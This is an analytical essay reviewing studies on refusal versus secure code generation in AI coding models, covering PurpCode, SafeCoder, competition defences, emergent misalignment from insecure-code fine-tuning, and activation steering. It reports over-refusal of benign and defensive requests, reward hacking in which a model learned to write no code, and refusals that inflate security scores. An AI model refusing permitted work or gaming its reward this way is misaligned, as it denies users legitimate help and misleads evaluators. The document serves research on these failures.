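Liu and colleagues report this increase without explaining it. A greater willingness to help with everything probably doesn't account for all of it, because harmful help rose by almost 17 points while answers to borderline benign requests rose by only 4. A side effect of fine-tuning seems more likely to me. If nearly all of ProSec's training examples end in code, as one would expect of a secure-coding method, the model was trained to answer requests and saw almost no examples of declining them.

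SafeCoder's rate of safe replies stayed at 99.5%, but it answered only 26.3% of borderline benign requests. Liu and colleagues conclude that its safety depends largely on refusing too much. Refusals could also have raised its secure-code scores. On CWEval, where a refusal counts as a failure, SafeCoder's score fell from 48% to 20%.

Some of the unanswered requests may not have been refusals. The judge model sorted replies as refusals, irrelevant, unsafe or appropriate, and only appropriate ones counted as answers. SafeCoder's model solved far fewer programming problems than before, so some of its replies could have been nonsensical. But the same kind of judge rated 97.6% of its conversations about basic security knowledge as appropriate, so the model could still give sensible answers.

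SafeCoder's model answered only 15.1% of one set of harmless requests unrelated to code. It is also unclear why training in secure coding would make a model refuse such requests. Tessa and colleagues concluded from their audit that SafeCoder relies too much on surface cues in the prompt. This might explain some of the refusals, because borderline prompts like these tend to contain alarming words.

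The experiment could hardly have detected an improvement in refusals from secure-code training, because the original model already gave safe replies to 99.1% of the attack requests. That left room for an improvement of at most 0.9 percentage points, though a decline could have been much larger. A model that started with weak refusals would make a fairer test.

### How PurpCode trains for both

PurpCode's first stage, rule learning, teaches the model to think through security rules before it answers. It has four steps:

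1. The researchers give the model a request together with general safety rules. For coding tasks, they add hints about the weaknesses that the task invites, because the full CWE catalogue is too long to include.
2. The model writes eight replies, each with a safety analysis followed by an answer.
3. Automatic checks look for weaknesses in the code, help with attacks, and code that doesn't work.
4. The researchers fine-tune the model on one reply that passed. They leave out the detailed hints, so the model has to learn to recall the relevant rules for itself.

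The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many tasks and training makes the replies with higher rewards more likely. The reward was originally all or nothing. Liu and colleagues found that the model then learned to write no code at all, since a reply without code always counts as secure. They switched to the graded scale mentioned earlier, which gives 1 for secure code, 0.8 for a refusal without code and 0 for vulnerable code. Refusals get partial reward because some coding requests are malicious, and because declining is better than handing over vulnerable code.

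The effect of the 0.8 depends on the model's other attempts at the same request. The training algorithm, GRPO, has the model write several replies and scores each one relative to the group:

score = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

A positive score makes that kind of reply more likely, and a negative score makes it less likely. Suppose the model writes four replies to a harmless request:

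| Replies | Rewards | Score of the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| One secure, one refusal, two vulnerable | 1, 0.8, 0, 0 | +0.77 |
| Three secure, one refusal | 1, 1, 1, 0.8 | −1.73 |

In the first case, the model usually writes vulnerable code, so training encourages it to refuse. In the second, it can already do the task safely, so training strongly discourages refusing. The refusal's score would still be −1.73 if refusals earned 0 instead of 0.8, because the formula divides by the spread of the rewards. The partial reward therefore doesn't make training discourage refusals any less on tasks where the model reliably writes secure code. On tasks where the model often fails, the partial reward could teach it to refuse honest developers, although the separate rewards for useful answers work against this.

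The final model doesn't seem to have become too cautious. It answered 97.9% of the borderline requests, while the original model answered 90.1%. Liu and colleagues also built XSCode, a set of 589 short, harmless coding requests that contain security terms. They counted a reply as a success only if the model didn't refuse and the code had no detected weakness. The success rate rose from 83.9% to 97.3%, so refusals can't explain the improvement in security on these requests.

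The gains look much smaller on CWEval, which runs the code: the share of secure, working programs rose only from 48% to 52%. All the scores in that row of the results table are multiples of 4%, which suggests a set of 25 tasks, so the improvement is probably one extra task. CodeGuru, the analyser that graded the CyberSecEval and competition code, also helped set the training reward, so the model may have learned to satisfy CodeGuru's rules in particular. The large gain on CodeLMSec, which uses a different analyser, CodeQL, suggests that the model learned more than that. Still, these results are better evidence that the model avoids patterns analysers can detect than that it writes more secure, working software.

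### Was the fall in safe replies due to chance?

The share of safe replies to CyberSecEval's attack requests fell from 99.1% to 96.2% during PurpCode's second stage. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to randomness in a saturated benchmark, and note that the share rose slightly when they repeated the experiment with a 32-billion-parameter model.

Chance could enter through the choice of test prompts or through the training run. The first can't easily explain the fall. With 1,000 prompts, the standard error of the difference is about

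√((0.991 × 0.009 + 0.962 × 0.038) / 1000) ≈ 0.7 percentage points

The 2.9-point fall is more than four times as large. Saturation doesn't explain it either, since a saturated test can still show a model getting worse, and harmful replies rose from about 9 to 38.

Chance in the training run is a more plausible explanation. Liu and colleagues reran the second stage from the same starting model using DAPO, a different way of choosing practice tasks. That version gave 99.2% safe replies to the attack requests, about 3 points better than the main version, but only 93.5% in the competition conversations, compared with 96.8% for the main version. These weren't exact repeats, because the method of choosing tasks differed, but they suggest that gaps of this size can arise without a real conflict between the two properties.

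The mix of training tasks is another possible explanation. For the 32B model, requests for help with attacks made up a quarter of the first-stage examples (8,000 of 32,000) but under 6% of the second-stage examples (8,000 of 143,000). A model might become less likely to refuse when a smaller share of its training examples teaches refusal. The 32B model's slight improvement counts against this explanation, and testing it properly would require several repeated runs at each model size.

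### Hokie Tokie's trade-off

PurpCode won the defenders' side of the 2025 Amazon Nova AI Challenge. Each defending team started from the same kind of model, with about 8 billion parameters, and had to protect it against both requests for malicious code and attempts to make it write vulnerable code.

Zeng, Dabas and colleagues (2025), of Virginia Tech's Hokie Tokie team, report in *Data is All You Need (Almost)* that model versions that were good at refusing malicious requests often wrote more vulnerable code, and that the reverse was also true. They therefore trained two specialist models on the same data, repeating the malicious requests more often for one and the vulnerable-code examples more often for the other.

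Each request goes first to the refusal specialist, which writes up to 100 tokens (short pieces of text). If these contain a word such as "sorry" or "cannot", the system sends a standard refusal. Otherwise, the original request goes to the secure-coding specialist. This check is quick and simple, but a helpful reply that began by explaining why a file "cannot" be opened would also trigger a refusal.

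The published results for successive versions don't show much of a trade-off. In the table, lower is better in every column except the last.

| Version | Complied with malicious requests | Vulnerable code | Complied, several turns | Vulnerable code, several turns | Benign requests answered after a malicious conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 77.0% | 27.8% | 91.5% | 42.2% | 98.3% |
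| First tournament | 6.7% | 14.4% | 45.7% | 46.6% | 71.1% |
| Second tournament | 2.2% | 10.7% | 62.7% | 57.8% | 59.3% |
| Preference training | 0.8% | 6.9% | 61.0% | 55.6% | 76.3% |
| Final two-model system | 1.4% | 6.7% | 34.0% | 22.2% | 96.6% |

For single requests, the rates of compliance with malicious requests and of vulnerable code both fell through the first three rounds of training. In longer conversations, both rates rose between the first and second tournaments and fell in the final system. The rates moved in opposite directions by a sizeable amount only at the start, when compliance in longer conversations halved and vulnerable code rose by about 4 points.

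But this isn't strong evidence against a trade-off. Every version learned from both kinds of examples, so the two rates could fall together without either kind of training helping the other. A conflict would show most clearly in separate scores for the two specialists, but the table gives only their combined result. The claim therefore rests mainly on the team's observations during development, which are some evidence but hard for outsiders to check.

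The measurements are also rough. Zeng and colleagues counted a reply as compliance if it contained a Python code block, whether or not the code would help an attacker. Their multi-turn prompts for vulnerable code came from attacks that had worked on earlier versions of the model, so the second-tournament version was likely to do badly on them.

False refusals were a clearer side effect of the early training. The second-tournament version answered only 59.3% of the benign requests that followed a malicious conversation. To counter this, the training data included pairs of requests that differed only slightly, such as one asking for a ransomware attack and another asking how such attacks work and how to reduce the risk. The final system answered 96.6%. But it scored 73.8% on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, compared with 87.8% for the second-tournament version.

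### AlquistCoder and the harder problem

AlquistCoder, from the Czech Technical University in Prague, came second to PurpCode. Kobza, Černý and colleagues describe its three models in *AlquistCoder*. An input filter classifies each request as benign, sensitive or malicious. The code model then writes a reply, and an output filter checks it for vulnerable code and can send it back for revision up to twice.

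The input filter blocked 95% of malicious requests from the team's own attack program, but only 14.5% of the prompts that rival teams sent during the tournaments. Kobza and colleagues think that letting the rest through was mostly correct. The attackers had largely given up on openly malicious requests and were asking for ordinary programs that are easy to write insecurely.

This also makes ProSec's score in the competition conversations less reassuring, because they come from the same contest. If most of those conversations asked for ordinary programs, few of them would have tested whether the model had become more willing to help with attacks.

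The output filter missed 34% of vulnerable code and wrongly flagged 10% of safe code. Most of AlquistCoder's improvement seems to have come from training the code model, first on good examples and then on pairs of replies. In a typical pair, the preferred reply was secure code from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the other was AlquistCoder's own vulnerable attempt.

| Version | Secure code | Successful attempts to draw out vulnerable code | Benign requests refused after a malicious conversation |
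|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's model | 42.8% | 38.8% | 0.0% |
| After training on good examples | 73.6% | 17% | 26.0% |
| After preference training, version 1 | 90.0% | 10% | 36.5% |
| After preference training, version 2 | 91.2% | 9.2% | 1.7% |

Between the last two rows, false refusals fell by almost 35 points while the secure-code score rose slightly, so the model didn't need to refuse harmless requests to score well on security. The table doesn't include compliance with malicious requests, so it can't show whether secure-code training changed it.

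Kobza and colleagues also tested the final code model with and without its filters on parts of CyberSecEval 2. For ordinary coding requests, the filters added little security and noticeably increased refusals. With the filters, 94.0% of the model's Python replies to instructions passed the insecure-code test, compared with 92.6% without them. False refusals rose from 3.9% to 12.0%, which the team attributes to the input filter.

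Muris Sladić, a security researcher on the team, told AIC FEE CTU, the university's artificial intelligence centre, that the team had made significant progress on malicious queries. The hardest part was stopping the model from writing vulnerable code in response to requests that looked benign. This is consistent with the numbers, but attackers also had good reason to focus on whichever weakness the defenders hadn't fixed.

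All of these experiments used models from 2025 with at most 32 billion parameters. Larger models may be better able to learn both skills, so a trade-off found in an 8B model may not exist in the leading models of late 2026.

### When training on insecure code spreads

In a 2025 experiment, Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code by fine-tuning them on about 6,000 examples with security flaws. The models began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. GPT-4o, for example, suggested violence as a way to make quick money. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when narrow training leads to bad behaviour in unrelated areas.

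The spread depends on the model. According to Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues saw the strongest effects in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Domingues and colleagues tested eight open models in 2026 and found much weaker ones. Their benchmark, EMERGE, measures eight kinds of misbehaviour before and after fine-tuning on each of 13 datasets, one of which is the insecure code. It expresses each change as a share of the room left for the model to get worse:

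shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a model gave discriminatory answers 10% of the time before training, a shift of 0.18 would raise this to about 26%.

After training on insecure code, the models scored 0.00 on the eight questions that most studies of emergent misalignment use, but discrimination shifted by an average of 0.18. This suggests that training on insecure code can affect unrelated behaviour without producing the dramatic answers seen in the original experiment, and that the eight questions alone can miss such effects.

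I am cautious about the 0.18 shift because each model had only one training run per dataset, and insecure code was the only dataset without a closely matched control. The secure-code version shares fewer than 5% of its prompts with the insecure-code dataset, so some of the shift could come from the prompts or from fine-tuning on code in general.

The newest models in the study shifted least across all 13 datasets, by an average of 0.079 for Gemma 4 31B and only 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Qwen's small shift may be partly an artifact of the training method, which adjusted attention, the mechanism that relates different parts of a text, in only a quarter of the model's layers.

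### Why an educational purpose helps

Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned models on the same insecure code, but with requests in which the user explained that the code was for a legitimate purpose, such as testing a security scanner. These models didn't start misbehaving outside coding tasks.

The likely reason is that the request changes what a model learns from the example about how to treat people. An assistant that hides a security flaw in an ordinary program harms a user who trusted it, but the same code is helpful if a teacher asked for the flaw. A model trained on the first kind of example may learn a general habit of acting against users, which the second kind gives it no reason to learn. Domingues and colleagues note that researchers still disagree about the cause, and that some emphasize the training process itself.

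Giordani looked for this difference in gradients computed on the Qwen model before its insecure-code training. A gradient is a list of numbers that gives the direction in which a training example would change the model. The two sets of examples have identical replies, so a model that learned only to copy code should get similar gradients from both. Gradients were often similar within a set, but between sets they were often unrelated or pointed in opposite directions.

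The word "opposite" may be too strong, because Giordani subtracted an average from the gradients before comparing them. If that average covered both sets, the subtraction could have created the opposition. For example, the gradients (3, 1) and (3, −1) point in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 on a scale from −1 to 1. Subtracting their average, (3, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a cosine similarity of −1. The result is still good evidence that the request affects what the model learns from the same code, but it is weaker evidence that the two kinds of training change the model in opposite directions overall.

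*Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) also suggests that the framing of training data matters. The study trained a Qwen model to state false versions of 12 recent facts. One version of the training data instructed the model to assert the falsehood and never admit that it was false. The other gave a coherent account of a world in which the claim was true, and caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. Models became more misaligned the more they still internally favoured the truth while asserting the falsehood.

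Training on insecure code could work in a similar way, changing a model's other behaviour more when the model recognises the flaw it is learning to write and has no good reason to write it. If so, flaws the model doesn't recognise would do less damage to its other behaviour, and a high insecure-code rate wouldn't by itself be a sign of bad intentions. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues didn't test code, so this is an extrapolation from their results on facts.

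Developers can't detect this risk by scanning the code in a training set. An analyser would find the same flaws in the educational examples as in the harmful ones, so someone also has to check the requests. This also means insecure code can have a place in safety training. The AlquistCoder team used examples of it with explanations of why each was unsafe, which presumably teaches a model something very different from flaws that nobody mentions.

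### Do these models help more with malware?

Giordani argues that training on insecure code weakens a model's earlier safety training rather than teaching new bad behaviour. If so, it might also weaken refusals. In one test, the original Qwen chat model gave a low probability to a sentence about wanting to kill dangerous humans. The version trained on insecure code gave it a much higher probability, close to that of the raw model before any safety training. This doesn't show that refusals weakened, because a model can become more likely to produce such a sentence and still refuse to write a keylogger.

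Domingues and colleagues found that the change in refusal rate, averaged over all 13 datasets, ranged from a fall of 6.3 percentage points for Ministral-3-14B to a rise of 3.8 points for Gemma-3-4B. These averages combine insecure code with bad medical advice, wrong mathematics and other material, so they don't isolate the effect of insecure code.

EMERGE is designed to measure spread to *unrelated* subjects, so when a model has trained on code, it also excludes requests for malware and other code, which make up 51 of the 400 prompts about dangerous content. The exclusion makes sense for a study of emergent misalignment, but the results can't show whether learning to write insecure code makes a model more willing to write malware. Domingues and colleagues have published their code, so other researchers could test the same models on those 51 prompts before and after training.

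## What inside a model produces each behaviour?

ProSec's training made a model's code more secure and its refusals weaker, which suggests that the two behaviours depend at least partly on different processes inside the model. One hypothesis is that refusal is mostly a single decision about the request, while secure coding consists of many small choices the model makes as it writes.

When a model's reply to a keylogger request opens with a refusal, that opening usually settles whether the model will comply. A login page, by contrast, needs a safe way to build the query, a safe way to store passwords, error messages that don't reveal which usernames exist, and sessions that expire. A mistake in any of these can help an attacker get in.

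Small error rates add up quickly when a program's security depends on many choices. If a program needs ten such choices and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that the whole program is secure is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If the model got each one right 95% of the time, the chance would be about 60%.

If refusal is one decision, the request should largely determine it before the model writes anything, and one change inside the model should switch refusals on or off across many subjects. If secure coding is many choices, correcting different weaknesses should involve different changes inside the model, no single change should help much, and models should often break rules they can state correctly.

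### Refusals in a cyber defence competition

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 conversations from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams protect live systems from professional attackers. The three models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, refused 12.2% of the requests, although every request was defensive. They refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell", compared with 11.2% of other requests. These figures include vague answers and advice to consult a professional, so the rate of outright refusal was lower.

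The models refused most often when students wanted to harden a system against attack (43.8%) or analyse malware (34.3%), and never when they wanted help reading logs. Saying that the work was authorised seemed to make refusal more likely. Requests that mentioned the competition or the student's defensive role were refused 21.8% of the time, compared with 11.6% for the rest. When the researchers reworded refused requests to remove these statements, the refusal rate for the same tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Part of that fall could be chance, because a second attempt at a refused request can only lower the rate. The rate reached 50% for requests with both attack vocabulary and a claim of authorisation, but the published percentages imply only about ten such requests.

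The 2.72 figure doesn't show that the words themselves caused the refusals. Campbell and colleagues describe the two groups of requests as equivalent in meaning, but students wrote them for different purposes, and someone who types "payload" is probably asking for something closer to an attack. The classifiers they trained to predict refusals also support this reading. They scored each one by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random refused request above a random answered one (guessing gives 0.5). A classifier given only whether a request contained attack vocabulary or a claim of authorisation scored 0.572, while one given a numerical summary of the whole request's meaning scored 0.827.

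This fits the idea of a single decision based on what the request resembles, but it gives weaker support for a contrast with secure coding, because insecure code is also partly predictable from the request. In LSCBench, the models' success depended heavily on the type of weakness the task made likely. A fair comparison would require training the same kind of classifier to predict insecure code. All three models also date from 2024, and recent Anthropic models assist with nearly all the legitimate requests in the company's own tests.

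### Recognising harm and refusing

Evidence from inside models is more direct. For each token a model reads or writes, each of its layers produces a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. Researchers can treat this list as a point in space and look for directions that correspond to an idea or behaviour.

Arditi and colleagues found such a direction for refusal by averaging a model's activations over harmful instructions and subtracting the average over harmless ones. Removing this direction from the activations stopped models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. These results are the best evidence for the one-decision half of the hypothesis.

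*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, July 2026) showed that the decision to refuse a request has at least two parts, recognising harm and moving towards refusal. The paper took one direction from the activations at the last token of the user's instruction, which indicate whether the request is harmful, and another from those just before the reply starts, which indicate whether the model will refuse. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, the two directions were closest around layer 12 and far apart in the late layers. Five model families showed a similar structure. A model can therefore represent a request as harmful without refusing it, or move towards refusing a request that it doesn't represent as harmful.

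Chua and colleagues found that a model's activations also signalled harm while it was writing a harmful answer, even in cases where they hadn't done so for the request, but by then the model usually carried on. When they trained models to link the two directions more tightly, attacks succeeded less than a quarter as often and false refusals did not increase. The training also included ordinary examples of refusals, so the tighter link may not explain all of the improvement.

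"Mostly one decision" therefore needs some qualification, since recognising harm and refusing can occur separately. When models refused students' requests in the cyber defence competition, they may or may not have recognised those requests as harmful. Measuring both directions on the competition requests in Llama 3.3, whose activations are open to inspection, would show which.

It is less clear how well this applies to malware, because the harmful prompts used to find these directions came from AdvBench, which mostly covers other subjects.

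### How researchers find a "security" direction

Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues (2026), in *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation*, used a similar method for secure coding in March 2026:

1. They collected pairs of short programs that do the same job, one secure and one with a known flaw.
2. They showed a model both programs, labelled A and B, and asked which it would choose. They filled in the secure program's letter as the answer and recorded the activations, then did the same with the insecure program's letter. The secure program was A about half the time, so that the letter itself wouldn't matter.
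3. They averaged the activations for each kind of answer and subtracted the insecure average from the secure one. The result is the security direction, *v*.
4. While the model wrote new code, they added this direction to the activations in one middle layer, at every token.

The last step replaces each list of activations *a* with

a + α × v

where α sets the strength. A positive α pushes the model towards secure code and a negative α pushes it away. With lists of only two numbers, a secure average of (4, 3) and an insecure average of (4, 1) would give v = (0, 2), and with α = 1 an activation of (7, 1) would become (7, 3). About 50 pairs were enough to find a stable direction.

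In one example, Llama 3.1 8B had to finish a web page that stores orders for shares. It pasted the username into the SQL query when pushed away from security, the same mistake as in the login page, but wrote a parameterised query when pushed towards security. The two versions also insert different numbers of values (three and four) into the same table, so at least one of them can't work.

The table gives the share of programs that passed both functional tests and two static analysers, on 91 tasks from the CodeGuard+ benchmark.

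| Model | Pushed away from security | Unchanged | Pushed towards security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 31.6% | 33.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.6% | 49.7% | 52.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 37.1% | 44.2% | 48.7% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 47.3% | 52.8% | 60.3% |
| Code Llama 7B | 42.9% | 42.1% | 48.2% |
| StarCoder2 7B | 42.2% | 45.5% | 46.4% |

Every model improved, by 0.9 to 7.5 points. On CWEval, which tests code by running it, the four models tested gained only 1.1 to 3.3 points. Pushing Llama 3.1 and Code Llama away from security didn't lower their scores. The direction clearly influences the code, but it controls security much less reliably than the refusal direction controls refusal. This comparison is rough because removing a direction completely is a different operation from adding a fixed amount of one.

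Wendlinger and colleagues conclude that models are often "aware" of flaws as they write them. In a program that hashed passwords with MD5, an outdated method, the activations pointed away from the security direction at the insecure tokens. "Aware" may be too strong, because a model could associate the name MD5 with bad practice from warnings in its training data without representing that this particular program is unsafe.

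### Different repairs, one shared direction

If secure coding is many separate choices, repairing a weak password hash should change a model's activations differently from repairing a predictable encryption key. Lu, Jayasundara and colleagues tested this in *Many Repairs, One Direction* (October 2026) with 48,000 pairs of programs in Java, TypeScript, C# and Python. The pairs covered ten kinds of mistake in using cryptography, and the two programs in each pair differed only in the choice that made the code secure or insecure.

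For each mistake in each language, the researchers averaged the change in activations between the insecure and secure programs. They compared these averages by cosine similarity, where 0 means two changes are unrelated. For each model, they also built a shared direction from all the repairs and added it to the activations while the model wrote new programs. The last three columns give the resulting gains in percentage points.

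| Model | Similarity, same mistake in different languages | Similarity, different mistakes in one language | Secure choice | Secure choice, with that mistake left out when building the direction | Secure choice and valid code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.61 | 0.13 | +15.0 | +13.2 | +9.7 |
| CodeGemma 7B | 0.67 | 0.11 | +10.4 | +8.3 | +5.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.67 | 0.10 | +10.8 | +10.2 | +5.7 |
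| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 0.69 | 0.12 | +5.3 | +3.9 | +2.3 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 0.65 | 0.11 | +6.9 | +6.5 | +5.0 |

The first two columns support the many-choices idea. Repairing a weak hash looks much the same in Java as in Python but has little in common with repairing a predictable key.

A direction built without any repairs to hash functions still helped with hash functions, which counts against the idea that secure coding choices are completely separate. Lu and colleagues also tried 40 tailored directions, one for each mistake in each language. In all five models, these produced slightly less code that was both secure and valid than the shared direction did. Secure coding seems to combine a modest general tendency with a lot of specific detail. Some models in LSCBench improved after one general sentence about security, which is consistent with this.

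All ten mistakes concern cryptography, though, and "use the stronger option" may be a simpler lesson than any that covers both SQL injection and memory errors. "Valid" means only that the code passed structural checks, such as parsing correctly and making the required calls, so some of these programs may not work. Doubling the strength of the push made more code invalid and lowered the share of secure, valid programs in four of the five models.

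### Comparing programs is easier than classifying them

In *When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say*, Melo, Catarino and colleagues (2026) found that a direction that influences new code can also help detect flaws, but only when there is something to compare the code with. They studied eight open models of 6.7 to 15 billion parameters, mainly on 1,618 pairs of C programs from before and after real vulnerability fixes. When both versions were available, the direction identified the vulnerable one in up to 87–88% of pairs. For single programs, a classifier that read the same activations had an AUC of only about 0.648.

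An invented example shows how both results can be true. Suppose the secure and vulnerable versions of one program score 2 and 3 along the direction, and those of another score 6 and 7. The vulnerable version scores higher in each pair, but no cut-off separates the secure versions from the vulnerable ones, because the second secure version scores higher than the first vulnerable one. The direction could therefore help a reviewer judge a change to existing code, but it would be poor at finding vulnerabilities in new files.

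The activations held much clearer information about the type of weakness. Melo and colleagues trained classifiers to tell two types apart among vulnerable programs, and the median AUC was 0.877. A direction built from one family of weaknesses ranked pairs from other families correctly about 84% of the time on average, though only 70–75% for injection attacks. These results again suggest a general signal alongside many specific ones.

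It is unclear what the general signal represents. Each pair consists of code before and after an edit, so the direction may partly capture what edited code looks like. The vulnerable versions were also about 20% longer on average. Correcting for length barely changed the single-program score, but length may still help with ranking pairs. The direction was nearly the same at layer 3 as at layer 23. Layer 3 is surprisingly early for a judgement about security, so the direction may reflect simpler features of the text. Melo and colleagues limit their conclusions to C code, open models of this size and simple classifiers.

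### Knowing a defence and leaving it out

*AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, July 2026) describes a study in which models named the exact defence a program needed and then wrote the program without it. The original report is Checkmarx's *The Weather Report: Capability Without Security*. Ilya Kabanov of The Weather Report Inc., an independent research organisation, carried out the study. Checkmarx, which sells application security tools, paid for it but left the design and conclusions to Kabanov's organisation.

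Kabanov tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 200 tasks from SusVibes and CyberSecEval. Their code worked in 83% to 95% of cases. Checkmarx reports that 24% to 36% of the working code was secure, while Lagonsin reports the same figures as a share of all answers. On either reading, most of the working code had the flaw that the task was designed to expose.

The models could often identify the right defence when asked directly. In several cases that Kabanov checked by hand, the model described the defence in its planning notes but left it out of its code. These cases show that the failure happens, but not how common it is.

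Accumulated small errors can't explain much of this, because each SusVibes task is built around one historical vulnerability. The models got a particular choice wrong even though they could describe it. A general reminder about security added only 1 to 8 points on the SusVibes tasks, but having the model first write a threat model (a list of likely attacks and defences) raised the share of secure, working answers to 43–49%. A security review afterwards raised it to 47–56%. Many failures therefore seem to happen because the model doesn't retrieve the right rule while writing, and others happen even when the rule is in its context.

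Patir, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, measured this gap more systematically. They turned 456 secure-coding rules into 6,382 questions with fixed answers, and compared models' scores on these questions with their results on CWEval and BaxBench. Models scored far above chance on the questions, and those that scored higher also wrote secure, working code more often. General ability could explain much of that correlation. The drop from knowledge scores to coding scores is also hard to interpret, because recognising a correct answer is easier than writing a whole program.

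In the analysis of individual programs, some worked but were open to attack and showed no sign of the relevant defence. Others followed a general rule such as "validate input" but were still vulnerable, because the rule doesn't specify which check a particular line needs. Even a model that knows the rule has to work out the details each time.

Much smaller models show a wider gap between what they write about security and what they do. Mahmud, Tasnim and colleagues (2026), in *Décalage*, had four code models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters write C++ functions from 166 sections of real requirements documents, explaining their reasoning before each function. Adding an instruction to write secure code changed both the reasoning and the code:

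| Measure | General prompt | Secure prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning steps about validation, resources, threats or prevention | 7.1% | 18.1% |
| Reasoning steps that refer to specific code | 46.5% | 38.2% |
| Functions with a recognisable check | 23% | 39% |

The researchers' test detected no check in at least half of the functions whose reasoning mentioned one. The extra reasoning about security was also no more common for requirements where security mattered, such as those about passwords, than for the rest. The instruction seems to have made the models discuss security in general rather than identify where it was needed.

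However, the test for checks looked for patterns such as a comparison followed by an error, so it could miss a valid check or count one unrelated to the reasoning. Over a quarter of the functions were also little more than placeholders, so some of the checks were missing because the models couldn't write the program at all. Models this small are a poor guide to the leading ones, but Kabanov's hand-checked cases suggest that the problem doesn't disappear in larger models.

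### Comparing refusal and security in one model

No published study appears to have measured how closely the refusal and security directions align in the same model, or to have changed each direction and tested both properties. Wendlinger and colleagues came closest by plotting the security directions of Llama 3.1 8B alongside directions for other behaviours, including refusal. The security directions formed a separate group, but the plot reduces 4,096 dimensions to two, which can distort distances. They report cosine similarities between security and two other concepts, functional correctness (0.02 in this model) and hallucination (−0.13), but not refusal.

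A similarity near zero wouldn't prove much anyway. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/√4096, or 0.016 in either direction, so nearly everything looks unrelated. A better experiment would change the model's behaviour:

1. Take Llama 3.1 8B, which Wendlinger and colleagues, Chua and colleagues and Lu and colleagues have all studied in some version.
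2. Derive the harmfulness and refusal directions from malicious coding requests and benign ones with similar vocabulary, so that they don't simply capture the subject.
3. Derive a security direction from pairs of programs that cover many types of weakness.
4. Add and subtract each direction in turn, along with a random direction of the same length, since any large disturbance can damage a model's code.
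5. Each time, measure malicious-request compliance, false refusals and the insecure-code rate, using tests that run the code.

If the two behaviours are separate, intervening on the refusal direction should change compliance and false refusals but leave the insecure-code rate about the same on requests that every version of the model answers. Intervening on the security direction should change the insecure-code rate but leave compliance and false refusals about the same. If pushing towards security also made the model refuse more, that would suggest a shared tendency towards caution. An overlap may be more likely in the harmfulness direction than in the refusal direction, because training on insecure code can change a model's behaviour on subjects unrelated to programming.

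## What goes wrong when one score covers both?

A model's refusals and the security of its code can change separately, so a single score for both loses information. Some evaluators publish a combined score on purpose, for example to rank contest entrants. Others produce one by accident because their test of secure code also gives credit for refusing.

### Refusals that pass as secure code

Some tests of secure code, such as CyberSecEval's, count a refusal as a pass. On these tests, if a model refuses a share *r* of benign requests, and a share *s* of the code it writes for the others is secure, its reported score is

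score = r + (1 − r) × s

Suppose a single score counts both refusals and secure code as safe. A model that refuses 40% of benign requests and writes secure code for half of the rest scores 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5, or 70%. A second model that answers every request and writes secure code 65% of the time scores 65% and ranks lower, even though it gives secure code for 65 of every 100 benign requests and the first model does so for only 30.

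Refusals add r × (1 − s) to the score, where r is the share of requests refused and s is the share of the model's code that is secure, so a model gains more from refusing when its code is less secure. Refusing 40% of requests adds 4 points if 90% of the model's code is secure, but 30 points if only 25% is. The leading models' code was secure close to 25% of the time on the difficult tasks in LSCBench, so refusing would have raised their scores substantially under a scoring rule like this.

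Readers can easily correct the error if the evaluator also publishes the refusal rate r, because s = (score − r) / (1 − r). In the example, (0.7 − 0.4) / 0.6 gives the true 50%.

Models can learn to exploit the same loophole during training, as happened when an early version of PurpCode's reward taught the model to write no code. SafeCoder's model refused many harmless requests, and its results show how much the scoring rule can change a conclusion. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, SafeCoder greatly raised the secure-code score on CodeLMSec but lowered the score on XSCode, which gives no credit for refusals, from 83.9% to 51.1%. The two tests use different prompts, so refusals may not explain the whole difference, but a buyer who saw only one of the scores would misjudge SafeCoder.

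The insecure-code rate leaves out refusals, which removes most of the problem, but a model can still lower its rate by refusing requests it would have handled badly. For example, a model might write secure code 90% of the time for 50 easy requests and 30% of the time for 50 hard ones. If it answers all 100, it writes 60 secure programs and has an insecure-code rate of 40%. If it refuses 40 of the hard ones, it writes 48 secure programs out of 60, and the rate falls to 20%, even though the model is no better at writing secure code and developers get 12 fewer secure programs.

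### What an average hides

Evaluators could instead measure the two properties correctly and then average them. Liu and colleagues didn't do this, but their CyberSecEval results for five models from other developers show what would happen:

| Model | Secure code | Safe replies to attack requests | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 72.3% | 98.1% | 85.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 67.9% | 99.7% | 83.8% |
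| Qwen3-32B | 68.1% | 98.3% | 83.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 67.5% | 96.8% | 82.2% |
| o4-mini | 64.5% | 99.6% | 82.1% |

Ranking the models by average score gives almost the same order as ranking them by secure code alone. Only Sonnet 4 and Qwen3-32B swap places, and their secure-code scores are 0.2 points apart. Although the average weights both scores equally, safe replies have far less influence on the ranking because the attack-request test is saturated. Its scores span 2.9 points, compared with 7.8 for secure code. For example, o4-mini ranks last overall despite coming second for safe replies.

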